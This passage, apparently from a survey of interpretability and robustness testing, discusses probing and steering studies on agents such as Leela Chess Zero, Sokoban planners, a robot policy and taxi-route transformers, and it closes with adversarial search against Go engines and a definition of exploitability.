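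Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play explains the forgotten puzzles. Of these puzzles, 87 percent involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent Leela played a quiet move instead. To test this explanation, they identified the change in activations that would make Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and steered in that direction at layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

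The steering result is weaker evidence for an override than this figure suggests. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same edit but failed 129 it had solved before. The edit recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but also 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. By these figures, nearly half of the 519 gains were on puzzles with no discarded solution to recover. The edit seems to make Leela more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Still, it worked almost twice as often where an earlier layer had found the move, so part of the effect probably comes from removing an override.

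The training objective does not explain the policy network's failure on the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of search, and when the team ran that search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of visits went to the correct move. Leela's value output also favored the position after the correct move in 97 percent of the puzzles. Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct the network's bias toward quiet moves. The complete engine still finds the solutions with enough search.

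The network uses the information about the winning line but gives it too little weight. This failure differs from the three diagnoses considered for KataGo, in which the information is absent, unused, or replaced by a proxy. A probe and an intervention can therefore both succeed on a position where the network still plays the wrong move.

### Planned routes in Sokoban

A different plan is easier to specify in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves do. Its network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them three times before each move.

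The team probed for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They labelled the squares using what the agent went on to do. Linear probes that read only one square's 32 numbers did far better than probes on the raw board. Across the whole grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the team made the agent wait for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent used the time to improve a plan.

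For the intervention, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Random vectors of similar size served as a control:

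| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent followed a whole route that the researchers had chosen, which is the kind of evidence we lack for Leela. However, random control vectors also succeeded about 30 percent of the time in five of the six conditions, and some sets did much better than others, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent abandon it. The contrast is clearest for the box's route at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The team made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

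Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual channels in another agent with the same architecture. For example, a high value at a square in one of these channels means that a box there will move right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as carrying the planned path. Wiping what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Wiping a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

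They also compared edits to these channels with edits along probe directions, by trying to make the agent take a different next action at 10,000 steps:

| Concept edited | Success with channels | Success with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Movement of the agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a "predictive, not causal" representation, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion is too strong for box movements, where the probe's edits worked nearly as well. The scores for the agent's movement were low partly because the test included steps where the agent was pushing a box, and the channels for its movement matter only when it is not. Bush and colleagues edited stretches where the agent was only walking, which may explain their much higher success. Edits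 to channels that hold only the next action succeeded 99.7 percent of the time, but these channels are so close to the output that the result is weak evidence about planning.

Once the team knew the channels, they could work out from the network's weights how a plan forms. The network extends paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can replace it. In one level, when the team forced the values at a wall to be positive, the agent planned a route through the wall.

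The same analysis found that the agent uses a proxy for route length. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, which favors short routes, but the agent's path channels do not represent length. The agent takes whichever path connects first, which is usually the shorter one because all paths grow at about the same speed. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

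The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards and could not solve a 16-by-16 level with a long zigzag route. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.2, it solved that level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. The agent apparently had the right procedure, but its signal was too weak to sustain a long path. The network's normal output stage only fits the original board size, so the researchers used a simpler substitute on larger boards, which may have contributed to some of the errors.

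### Task progress in a robot policy

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for a less obvious concept, how far a robot has got with its task. They studied π0.5, a model that takes camera images, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Their version had trained on ten simulated tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate. At step t of a successful demonstration with T steps, the label was

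τ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They distinguish three grades of evidence, and illustrate them with a different concept, the height of the object that the instruction names:

- *Weak decodability*: a probe is accurate on new inputs of the kind it trained on. If every training instruction named a red mug, the probe might simply track the red mug.
- *Strong decodability*: the same probe, without retraining, stays accurate when researchers change the input so that the concept's value changes. If the instruction now names a blue bowl, the probe should report the bowl's height.
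- *Steerability*: shifting the activation along the probe's weights until the probe reads the new value makes the robot act as it would if the input had really changed.

Steerability is a demanding standard for calling a concept "used", because the robot's actions must match those the changed input would produce, not just shift toward them.

A probe on the first layer of the model's language component predicted progress with an r² of 0.95. But its output barely changed when the team swapped the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple". It had apparently learned to predict progress from the images alone. The team then trained another probe at layer 10, with training data that included swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the swap, but its r² on ordinary instructions was only 0.33.

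Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability, but it doesn't meet their own definition, because the probe had to be trained on the kind of change it was meant to generalize to. The label is also a proxy, because nobody ran the robot to measure its progress on the swapped task. The result does show that the activations contain information about whether the instruction matches what is happening in the scene.

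The robot's actions did not follow that information. In a test on the fruit task, the team replaced the target's name with the name of another object in the scene, and the robot still reached for the original target in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the positions of the target and another object, the robot grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes. It had largely memorised where the target usually lies. This resembles the hypothetical delivery robot that drove onto a bridge its own activation marked as closed.

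Steering also failed. The team edited the first layer so that its probe showed 20 percent more progress. Probes on later layers gave the same readings as before, and the robot's actions stayed far from those 20 percent later in the demonstration. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is not steerable, but acknowledge that they tried only one direction at one layer with one strength. The test also covered only five demonstrations. Since the readings after the first layer did not change, later layers may have recomputed progress from the images or never used that direction. An edit at layer 10 could still work. The robot may also not need the concept, if the current image is enough to determine its next movement.

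The probe was still useful for detecting disturbed camera images. When noise, blur, odd colours or an obstruction affected the images, the progress it predicted stalled. Comparing predicted with expected progress identified disturbed episodes with an AUC of 0.960. The best competing detector, which had been trained on other kinds of disturbance, scored 0.894.

Language models that write stories show a similar mismatch between decoding and steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that probes predicted the type of the next event better in Gemma than in three other models. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering along the probe's direction controlled how often OLMo wrote events that change relationships between characters, but not how often Gemma did, even though OLMo's probe scores were somewhat lower.

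### Edits that must start a sequence of states

Most steering tests check what a network does immediately after an edit. Liu and Chen (2026) set a harder test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, where the network must continue the intended sequence of events by itself after a single edit. Their network is a world model, which predicts how an environment will change. Its internal state has 192 numbers, and the environment is a simulated box in which two discs move and collide.

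Suppose the edit is meant to make one disc move faster to the right. The network then predicts the next 12 steps without new observations. Its predictions must match what the simulator produces when that disc speeds up, including any later collision, and quantities that should not change must stay as they were.

To build the edits, Liu and Chen gave the network 1,024 pairs of histories that differed only in one disc's velocity at the last moment. They recorded how its internal state differed within each pair and found the few directions that captured most of these differences. The edit is

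h' = h + Uc

where the columns of U are those directions and c says how far to move along each. A linear formula computes c from the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change. It never sees the internal state that a real change would have produced, so it can't simply copy the answer.

Edits with one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number that passed. Liu and Chen then kept the procedure fixed and applied it to three newly trained networks. The edits passed in two of them. In the third, they succeeded in 97 percent of cases with a collision but only 71 percent of cases without one. Random edits of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended result.

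Small changes to a disc's position gave a negative result that would have looked like a success without controls. The network's predictions were accurate enough to pass the basic test after the intended edit, but also after a random edit or no edit. The test did not distinguish the intended edit from one aimed at the wrong disc.

The four directions contain only part of the network's information about velocity. In a linear approximation of the network's behaviour, more than 97 percent of an edit's effect had spread outside them after one step. The study shows that the network's predictions depend on velocity in the right way over several steps, but it did not test an agent that chooses actions, since every action in the tests was zero. An agent that planned with those predictions could still choose badly.

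### How far these studies looked for failures

Like any intervention, these edits provide evidence only about the cases tested, and the teams differ in how hard they looked for failures:

| Study | Cases used for the main intervention | Search for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | About 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves | None, since they removed the puzzles it fails |
| Sandmann and colleagues | 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solves and the output does not | Systematic, within an existing database |
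| Bush and colleagues | 400 levels with a short and a long route | Limited: they also edited the agent in levels it normally fails |
| Taufeeque and colleagues | 10,000 steps from standard levels | Limited: handmade levels, including larger boards |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Five demonstrations | Limited: swapped words, swapped objects and four kinds of image disturbance |
| Liu and Chen | Small velocity changes for two discs | Limited: position changes, and nearby moments in time |

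Only Sandmann and colleagues searched systematically for cases where an agent represents the right answer internally but acts wrongly. Bush and colleagues show their agent planning successfully in unfamiliar levels, such as ones with extra boxes or walls that appear partway through, but they give these as examples of its abilities and don't estimate how often its plans fail.

The systematic search also misses puzzles for which no layer of Leela produced the correct move. The published figures imply that there are roughly 690 of these in the general set of 10,000, about 1.5 times as many as the puzzles where Leela found the correct move and then discarded it. Look-ahead itself may have failed in the puzzles that no layer solved, and repeating the probe and patching tests on them would show whether the network represents the winning line at all.

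## Testing behaviour on cases outside the training data

Researchers can also test behaviour directly by putting the agent in a situation where using a concept, but not its proxy, leads to the right action. This test needs no access to the activations, so it works on any agent, but the result doesn't show what happened inside the network.

### Building a test for one concept

The board game Hex offers a simple example. Two players take turns filling cells on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board. A bridge is two pieces of the same colour separated by two empty cells, each of which touches both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other.

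An agent can win an ordinary game without having to defend a bridge. In a forced test, the researchers make the defence necessary by arranging the board so that the opponent wins by taking both A and B, then playing A for the opponent. Any reply except B then loses.

The agent might still play B for some other reason, so the test should use positions where the likely proxies recommend a different move. Suppose an agent that uses the concept passes 95 percent of tests, and an agent that uses a proxy passes 90 percent because the proxy usually agrees with the concept. A pass is then only 0.95/0.90 = 1.06 times as likely from the first agent as from the second. On positions where the proxy agent passes only 5 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

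Minimal pairs guard against an agent that always reacts the same way. A Go test could use a ring that the opponent will capture unless the engine defends it at once. An engine that defended every ring would pass without judging whether any of them was in danger. Researchers could therefore pair each position with one where a small change makes the ring safe and a defensive move would lose a race elsewhere. An engine that always defends would get half of the positions right but no complete pair. The pairs that Wang and colleagues built for KataGo could not serve this purpose, because closing the loop did not change the best move.

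A test can go beyond the training data by changing the size, frequency or combination of familiar things. The 16-by-16 Sokoban levels were larger than the 10-by-10 boards on which the agent was trained. Changing the frequency makes rare cases common but keeps the rules the same. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconstruct a chess position from the list of moves, includes legal positions that differ sharply from those in human games, because a model could do well on human games by memorising common openings. A test can also combine familiar features that rarely occur together, such as when a taxi has already driven a long way and is still far from its destination.

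These changes can also cause failures unrelated to the concept. For example, the Sokoban agent's output stage did not fit larger boards. Researchers therefore need control cases that are equally large or unusual but don't require the concept.

### Showing that a case was rare in training

Almost every position from the middle of a Go or chess game is new, so a test position's absence from the training data means little. How often its relevant feature occurred in that data matters more. Researchers can run the code that labels the test cases on a random sample of the training data and report how often the feature occurs in the sample and in the test set.

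If the feature appears in none of n sampled positions, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Finding no large endangered rings in 100,000 positions would put the rate below about 0.003 percent, but a training set of a billion positions could still contain up to 30,000 positions with such rings. For an agent that learns from its own games, the sample should come from all of training, since its style of play changes as it improves.

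A low count shows that the case was rare, but not that its rarity caused the failure. To test whether it did, researchers can add such cases to the training data and see whether the failure disappears on new cases of the same kind.

### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared probes with behavioural tests for nine Hex concepts in an AlphaZero-style agent that plays on a 9-by-9 board. The agent's search examines 64 positions per move, and as Black it won 92 percent of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program. They made this comparison on 21 versions of the agent saved during training.

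Seven of the concepts are positive, meaning they suggest a move. They include the bridge, larger connecting patterns and two kinds of ladder. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, are negative and suggest moves to avoid. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. A captured cell belongs to a small group of empty cells that one player effectively owns, because that player can respond to any opposing piece placed there by making it useless.

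For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards for the probes, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. They placed the pattern at different points on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random. They measured selectivity with a control that moved every cell's contents to another cell in the same way on every board, which keeps all the information but destroys the patterns.

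Each behavioural test used 100 constructed boards. Each board contained the pattern, connected to the owner's edges, and an opposing chain that would win if the owner failed to complete the pattern. The agent passed if it made the expected moves, which also won the game. For the negative concepts, the agent played both sides to the end of the game and passed if it never filled the dead or captured cell.

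Probes detected the concepts well above the control. They worked best in the final layers when the pattern could decide the game at once, and in the middle layers when it mattered only later. By the end of training, the agent used all seven positive concepts to win. In about 25 percent of the test games for dead and captured cells, it still made at least one pointless move during the rest of the game.

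A perfect score on 100 boards is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent. The agent could also be relying on a proxy. Lovering and colleagues point out that an agent could pass every positive test by interrupting whichever enemy chain is about to win. They reply that the agent's scores differed somewhat between concepts, and that it would still need the pattern to interrupt the chain. But the differences were small, so a general habit of blocking could account for much of the success.

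### What search contributes

Lovering and colleagues recorded when the behavioural score and the probe score for each concept first rose 5 percent above their starting values. For most concepts, the behavioural score did so first. Taken alone, this suggests that the agent used the concepts before its network represented them.

This is possible because the behavioural tests measured the complete agent, including search, while the probes read only the network. In a forced position, search can find the saving move by looking ahead and ruling out the moves that lose, without any internal representation of a bridge. The policy output, tested without search, started to pass later than the complete agent, which is expected because it learns to imitate search.

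This account is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The probes classified boards by whether a pattern was present anywhere on them, while the behavioural tests checked for a particular reply on a different set of boards. A closer comparison would test the probes and the policy output, without search, on the same positions.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal test. They did not check whether the agent misuses a concept on boards where its network fails to recognise that concept, and they did not alter the network's activations to see whether the agent's moves changed.

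### Harmless mistakes

An agent that makes a pointless move in Hex may still recognise a dead cell. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so wasting a turn doesn't affect its reward when a win or loss is already certain.

In one position in the supplement to the Hex study, Black could end the game at once, but search usually chose a move that delayed the win by a turn. In another, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Most of the available moves had values above 0.98, where 1 is a certain win. When Lovering and colleagues removed the opponent's threat from the tests for positive concepts, the agent passed fewer of them because it could win more slowly. They therefore included the threat in the main tests to rule out slower wins.

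But the network may also fail to recognise some dead cells, since probes for the negative concepts were less accurate than those for the positive ones. Lovering and colleagues leave both explanations open, calling the agent "blind or agnostic" to some winning moves. Pairs of boards could help decide between them. Both boards in a pair would contain the same dead cell, but wasting a turn would lose the game on only one of them. An agent that filled the cell only where the wasted turn was harmless would be indifferent, while one that filled it on both boards would be making a real mistake.

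The same objection doesn't apply to KataGo's failures with rings. Saving a ring may be unnecessary when KataGo has a large lead, but in the games it lost, the capture turned a winning position into a losing one.

### Valid turns and forced detours

Navigation agents can also look competent until someone forces them off their usual path. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each example listed a starting point, a destination and a sequence of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The models never saw a map. Some learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

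Nearly 100 percent of the models' preferred next turns were legal. A linear probe recovered the taxi's current intersection with 91 percent accuracy in the model trained on shortest routes and 99 percent in the one trained on random walks.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The replacement was either random or the legal turn that the model considered least likely. The table shows how often the complete route stayed valid, with standard errors of up to 5 points:

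| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes | Least likely turn | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Least likely turn | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The rate of legal turns had hidden this weakness because a high rate is easy to achieve. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that ignores all previous moves and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

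They also compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both, but the model trained on random walks did so only half the time. When they drew the map implied by its routes, it contained flyovers and streets with impossible directions. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

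### A faithful map with an unreliable position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. From the activations at layer 18, they could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy.

The model also uses this information. In one experiment, researchers picked two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. After the taxi drove to X, they subtracted the direction for X from the activation and added the direction for T. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 percent of cases when they used random intersections.

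The failures come from how the model stores the taxi's position. Directions for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation, so they overlap. The signal for the true intersection is the strongest on ordinary routes, but on difficult routes it weakens while noise grows, and the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The model then makes a move that would be legal at that other intersection but may be illegal at the true one.

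Beckmann and colleagues measured how rare it was in training for the taxi to have both a long route behind it and a distant goal. They counted states where the taxi had made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.4 percent of states on held-out routes of the kind used in training, but 32.3 percent of states in the harshest detour test. A single forced turn did little damage, but repeated forced turns pushed the taxi into these unfamiliar states.

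As a final check, they added the direction for the true intersection after every move. Success on detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. On a test with distant destinations but no forced turns, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The edit removed about two thirds of the failures in the easier test but only about a quarter of the detour failures. Position errors clearly cause some of the detour failures, but this experiment does not explain most of them.

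Both studies are right about different things. Vafa and colleagues judged whether a model had recovered a map by the routes it accepts, and by that standard this model failed. Their test also revealed a weakness that the probe's 99 percent score had not. But behavioural failures cannot show whether the model's map is wrong or the model has lost track of its position on an accurate map, and those faults need different fixes.

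### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Another way to leave the training data is to change the task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets orbiting a sun. It learned from 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted new orbits with an r² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it would apply Newton's law of gravitation to new problems:

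F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

An "inductive bias probe" continues training the model on a small dataset for a new task, then tests how the model extends what it learns to other cases. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it changes the network. A model that already represents the relevant masses, positions and velocities should need few examples to learn a simple function of them.

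The team gave the model the true force at 1 percent of the points on orbits from our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to find the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and three did not contain distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

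Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample. Its poor predictions are good evidence that it does not apply Newton's law. The formulas are weaker evidence that it has five other laws, because a program that fits formulas to erratic predictions is likely to return a different odd formula each time. The comparison model also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. The transformer saw only positions, and a light planet's mass is hard to infer from these because it barely affects the orbit. This disadvantage does not explain why most of the formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

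The same study found a more specific proxy in Othello. When the team trained sequence models to output the full board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true one. The models had apparently learned to group boards by their legal moves, which is all they needed to predict legal moves. This grouping doesn't rule out a more detailed representation. The taxi model also uses similar directions to represent intersections with the same legal turns, and Beckmann and colleagues found that this makes many of its position errors harmless.

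Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the input. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stand for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly (r² of 0.86). The team trained new networks on plain numbers, with noise added to make them stable. A network that could see 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (r² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The pattern reversed in a network that could see only two positions, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

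The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, is therefore a good solution to the training task, and a network can predict better without having learned the force. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in unfamiliar situations, but their evidence comes from linear probes, not from new tasks.

### Fortresses and Penrose positions in chess

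Chess players have long composed positions to fool computers. In a fortress, the weaker side can draw because the opponent cannot break through, however many extra pieces it has. Penrose positions, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, are extreme examples. In the original, White draws by moving the king to a neighbouring light square, and any other move loses.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on 53 positions of these kinds, with a million search steps for each. They then let it play training games that started from such positions, without giving it the solutions:

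| Added starting positions in training | Positions tested | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole set | 3.64% |
| The whole set | The same set | 96.23% |
| A random part of the set | The rest of the set | 88.24% |
| One Penrose position | Another Penrose position | 11.76% |

The jump from 4 to 96 percent shows that AlphaZero's network and search can handle these positions after suitable practice. It had probably never met anything like them before, although Zahavy and colleagues infer this from how people composed the positions, not from a count of similar positions in the training data. The last two rows are better evidence of whether AlphaZero learned the concept. It did well with a random split, which puts similar positions in both the practice and test sets. It mostly failed when it practised on one Penrose position and was tested on another. It seems to have learned how to play particular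 families of positions without learning when a weaker side is safe in general. The sets are small, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

An agent can also make a correct move while misjudging the position. In one of the positions, White has only two legal moves and both draw, so AlphaZero could not choose wrongly. Its network still predicted a win for White until search corrected this to a draw. In the original Penrose position, the network again predicted a win for White, and search changed this to a loss, which is also wrong. After practising on the puzzles, the network evaluated both positions as draws without search. Researchers should therefore record an agent's evaluation as well as its move, both with and without search.

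Zahavy and colleagues also describe earlier work by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, who added or removed pieces in fortresses and tested versions of Leela Chess Zero on the resulting positions. Even the best network did not solve all of them after a million search steps. Sometimes the search never examined the right move for long enough. At other times it found the move, but the engine still evaluated the position incorrectly.

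### Combining probes with behavioural tests

A behavioural test and a probe are more informative together if researchers run both on the same unfamiliar cases. They would train the probe on ordinary cases, freeze it, and compare its readings with the agent's actions:

| Frozen probe | Behaviour | Where the failure probably lies | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No failure on these cases | Whether an intervention changes the action, and whether a proxy could also pass |
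| Correct | Wrong | After the point where the probe reads: later layers ignore the information, give it too little weight or lack something else they need | Whether strengthening the information corrects the action |
| Wrong | Correct | Perhaps only in the probe: the network may encode the concept differently here, search may supply the answer, or the test may not require the concept | Whether a retrained probe succeeds, and whether the agent still passes without search |
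| Wrong | Wrong | At or before the point where the probe reads: the network has lost the information, never computed it or uses a proxy | Whether a retrained probe succeeds, and whether supplying the correct value restores the action |

The second row includes the chess puzzles that an intermediate layer of Leela solved but its final output did not. The Hex agent early in training resembles the third row, although the probes and behavioural tests used different boards.

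Average decoding accuracy can put an agent in the wrong row of the table. When Beckmann and colleagues tested the taxi model with distant destinations, they could still read the current intersection with 99 percent accuracy, yet 8.5 percent of routes included an illegal move. The 99 percent covers every move on every route, and most moves are legal, so it doesn't show that the reading was correct just before the illegal ones. In at least 53 percent of the cases where the model made an illegal move, the strongest signal just before it belonged to the wrong intersection. In the detour test the figure was at least 82 percent, so most of the detour failures belong in the last row. In a further 24 percent of cases in the first test and 9 percent in the detour test, the strongest signal was correct, but weaker signals for other intersections apparently led to the illegal move.

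The results also depend on how researchers extract the information. For the model trained on shortest routes, Vafa and colleagues recovered the current intersection with 91 percent accuracy using a linear probe trained on the last layer. Beckmann and colleagues compared activations with the average for each intersection and reached only 19 percent for a model of the same kind. Researchers should try more than one kind of probe before concluding that information is missing.

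### Who chooses the unfamiliar cases

A behavioural test covers only the changes the tester thought of. A tester who tried detours on no more than 10 percent of turns would have given the random-walk taxi model a perfect score. A test can also be unrealistically hard. No real driver has to abandon the planned route at three turns out of four, so failing under those conditions may be weak evidence of how the model would perform in ordinary use.

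Testers can reduce both risks by deriving the cases from the agent's intended use, choosing them before seeing any results, and increasing the difficulty in steps. The detour table is useful because it shows where each model starts to fail. But increasing the difficulty in one direction doesn't test how a model behaves in other directions.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, show how much the choice of test cases matters. They trained small transformers on lists of chess moves and had each model play Black against a program that always made legal moves. The program succeeded if the model answered with an illegal move. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the program succeeded in 17.2 percent of games when it played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, 51.6 percent when it played those with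 the lowest probability, and 67.3 percent when it played random moves.

For a model trained on 16 million human games, random moves caused an error in 10.7 percent of games, compared with 28.7 percent for the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. Random play was less like the training data but caused errors less often, possibly because it tends to lose quickly, which leaves fewer chances for one to occur.

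Another method, unlike these, looked for errors directly. The program chose each move to make an illegal reply as likely as possible, and it got the model trained on random games to make an illegal move 97.2 percent of the time.

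## Searching for failures with a trained adversary

The program that made the chess model play illegal moves chose each of its own moves for that purpose. A deliberate search like this can find failures that ordinary tests almost never encounter. In a game, another agent can do this search by learning from experience how to make its opponent fail.

### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, which makes them at least as rare as the bridges where the delivery robot went wrong. A tester who watched 1,000 ordinary games would have at least a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000) of seeing none. For a failure to occur, the engine must also misjudge the ring. If it misjudges half of them, the chance of seeing no failure rises to at least 61 percent (0.9995^1000).

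A test with no failures is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. After 1,000 games without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to opponents like those in the test. An opponent who can steer most games towards a ring can raise the failure rate from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured the problem on a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling. After training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the training took, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall.

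The team found falls much faster by training a network to predict which starting poses are dangerous. They trained it on falls by versions of the agent from earlier in training, which fall more often. They then drew many poses, ran the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. Across five agents, finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car, finding a failure took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

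Such a search can also estimate the ordinary failure rate if it weights each failure by how often its starting condition occurs naturally, relative to how often the test selects it. If every trial uses a condition that the test selects 100 times more often than it occurs naturally, then 50 failures in 1,000 trials imply a rate of 50 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.05 percent. The predictor helps only if the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions. The estimate also needs a known range of starting conditions, which doesn't exist when the danger comes from an opponent's choices over 200 moves.

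The advantage of a targeted search may grow with the complexity of the game. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary chooses when to remove some of a poker agent's legal options. Its advantage over random removal rose from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary with a method they call victim-play. Unlike in self-play, the victim's network stays frozen. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would teach it to imitate the victim. It can run the victim's network on any position but has no access to the network's weights.

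The adversary also uses its own network to explore its own moves during search, but draws the replies from the victim's policy output. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searcher would. Suppose an attacking move wins if the victim ignores it and loses otherwise. If the search modeled a sensible opponent that ignored the threat 5 percent of the time, the move would be worth 0.05 and the adversary would avoid it. If the victim's policy output gives a 90 percent chance of ignoring the threat, the move is worth 0.9.

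This model of the victim is inaccurate, because the real victim also searches before it moves. Wang and colleagues tried simulating that search in full, but this multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits in the victim's search. An adversary using the model without search could still beat victims that searched heavily.

A new adversary with random weights loses almost every game to a strong engine, so it learns little from wins and losses. KataGo's training code helps by also making the network predict details such as who will own each point, which it can learn from lost games. The team also used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, starting with an early version of KataGo without search and moving to a harder victim whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary reached the strongest network, the team gradually increased the victim's search, up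 to 131,072 visits per move. Training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), about 14 percent of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate went into the victim.

### Exploitability

Game theorists measure an agent's worst case by its exploitability. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent π has exploitability

e(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

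Here v* is the result that perfect play guarantees, b(π) is the strongest opponent against this agent, and v(π, b(π)) is the agent's average result against that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0. An agent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, does worst against an opponent who always plays paper. It loses half of those games and wins a quarter, so its exploitability is 0.25.

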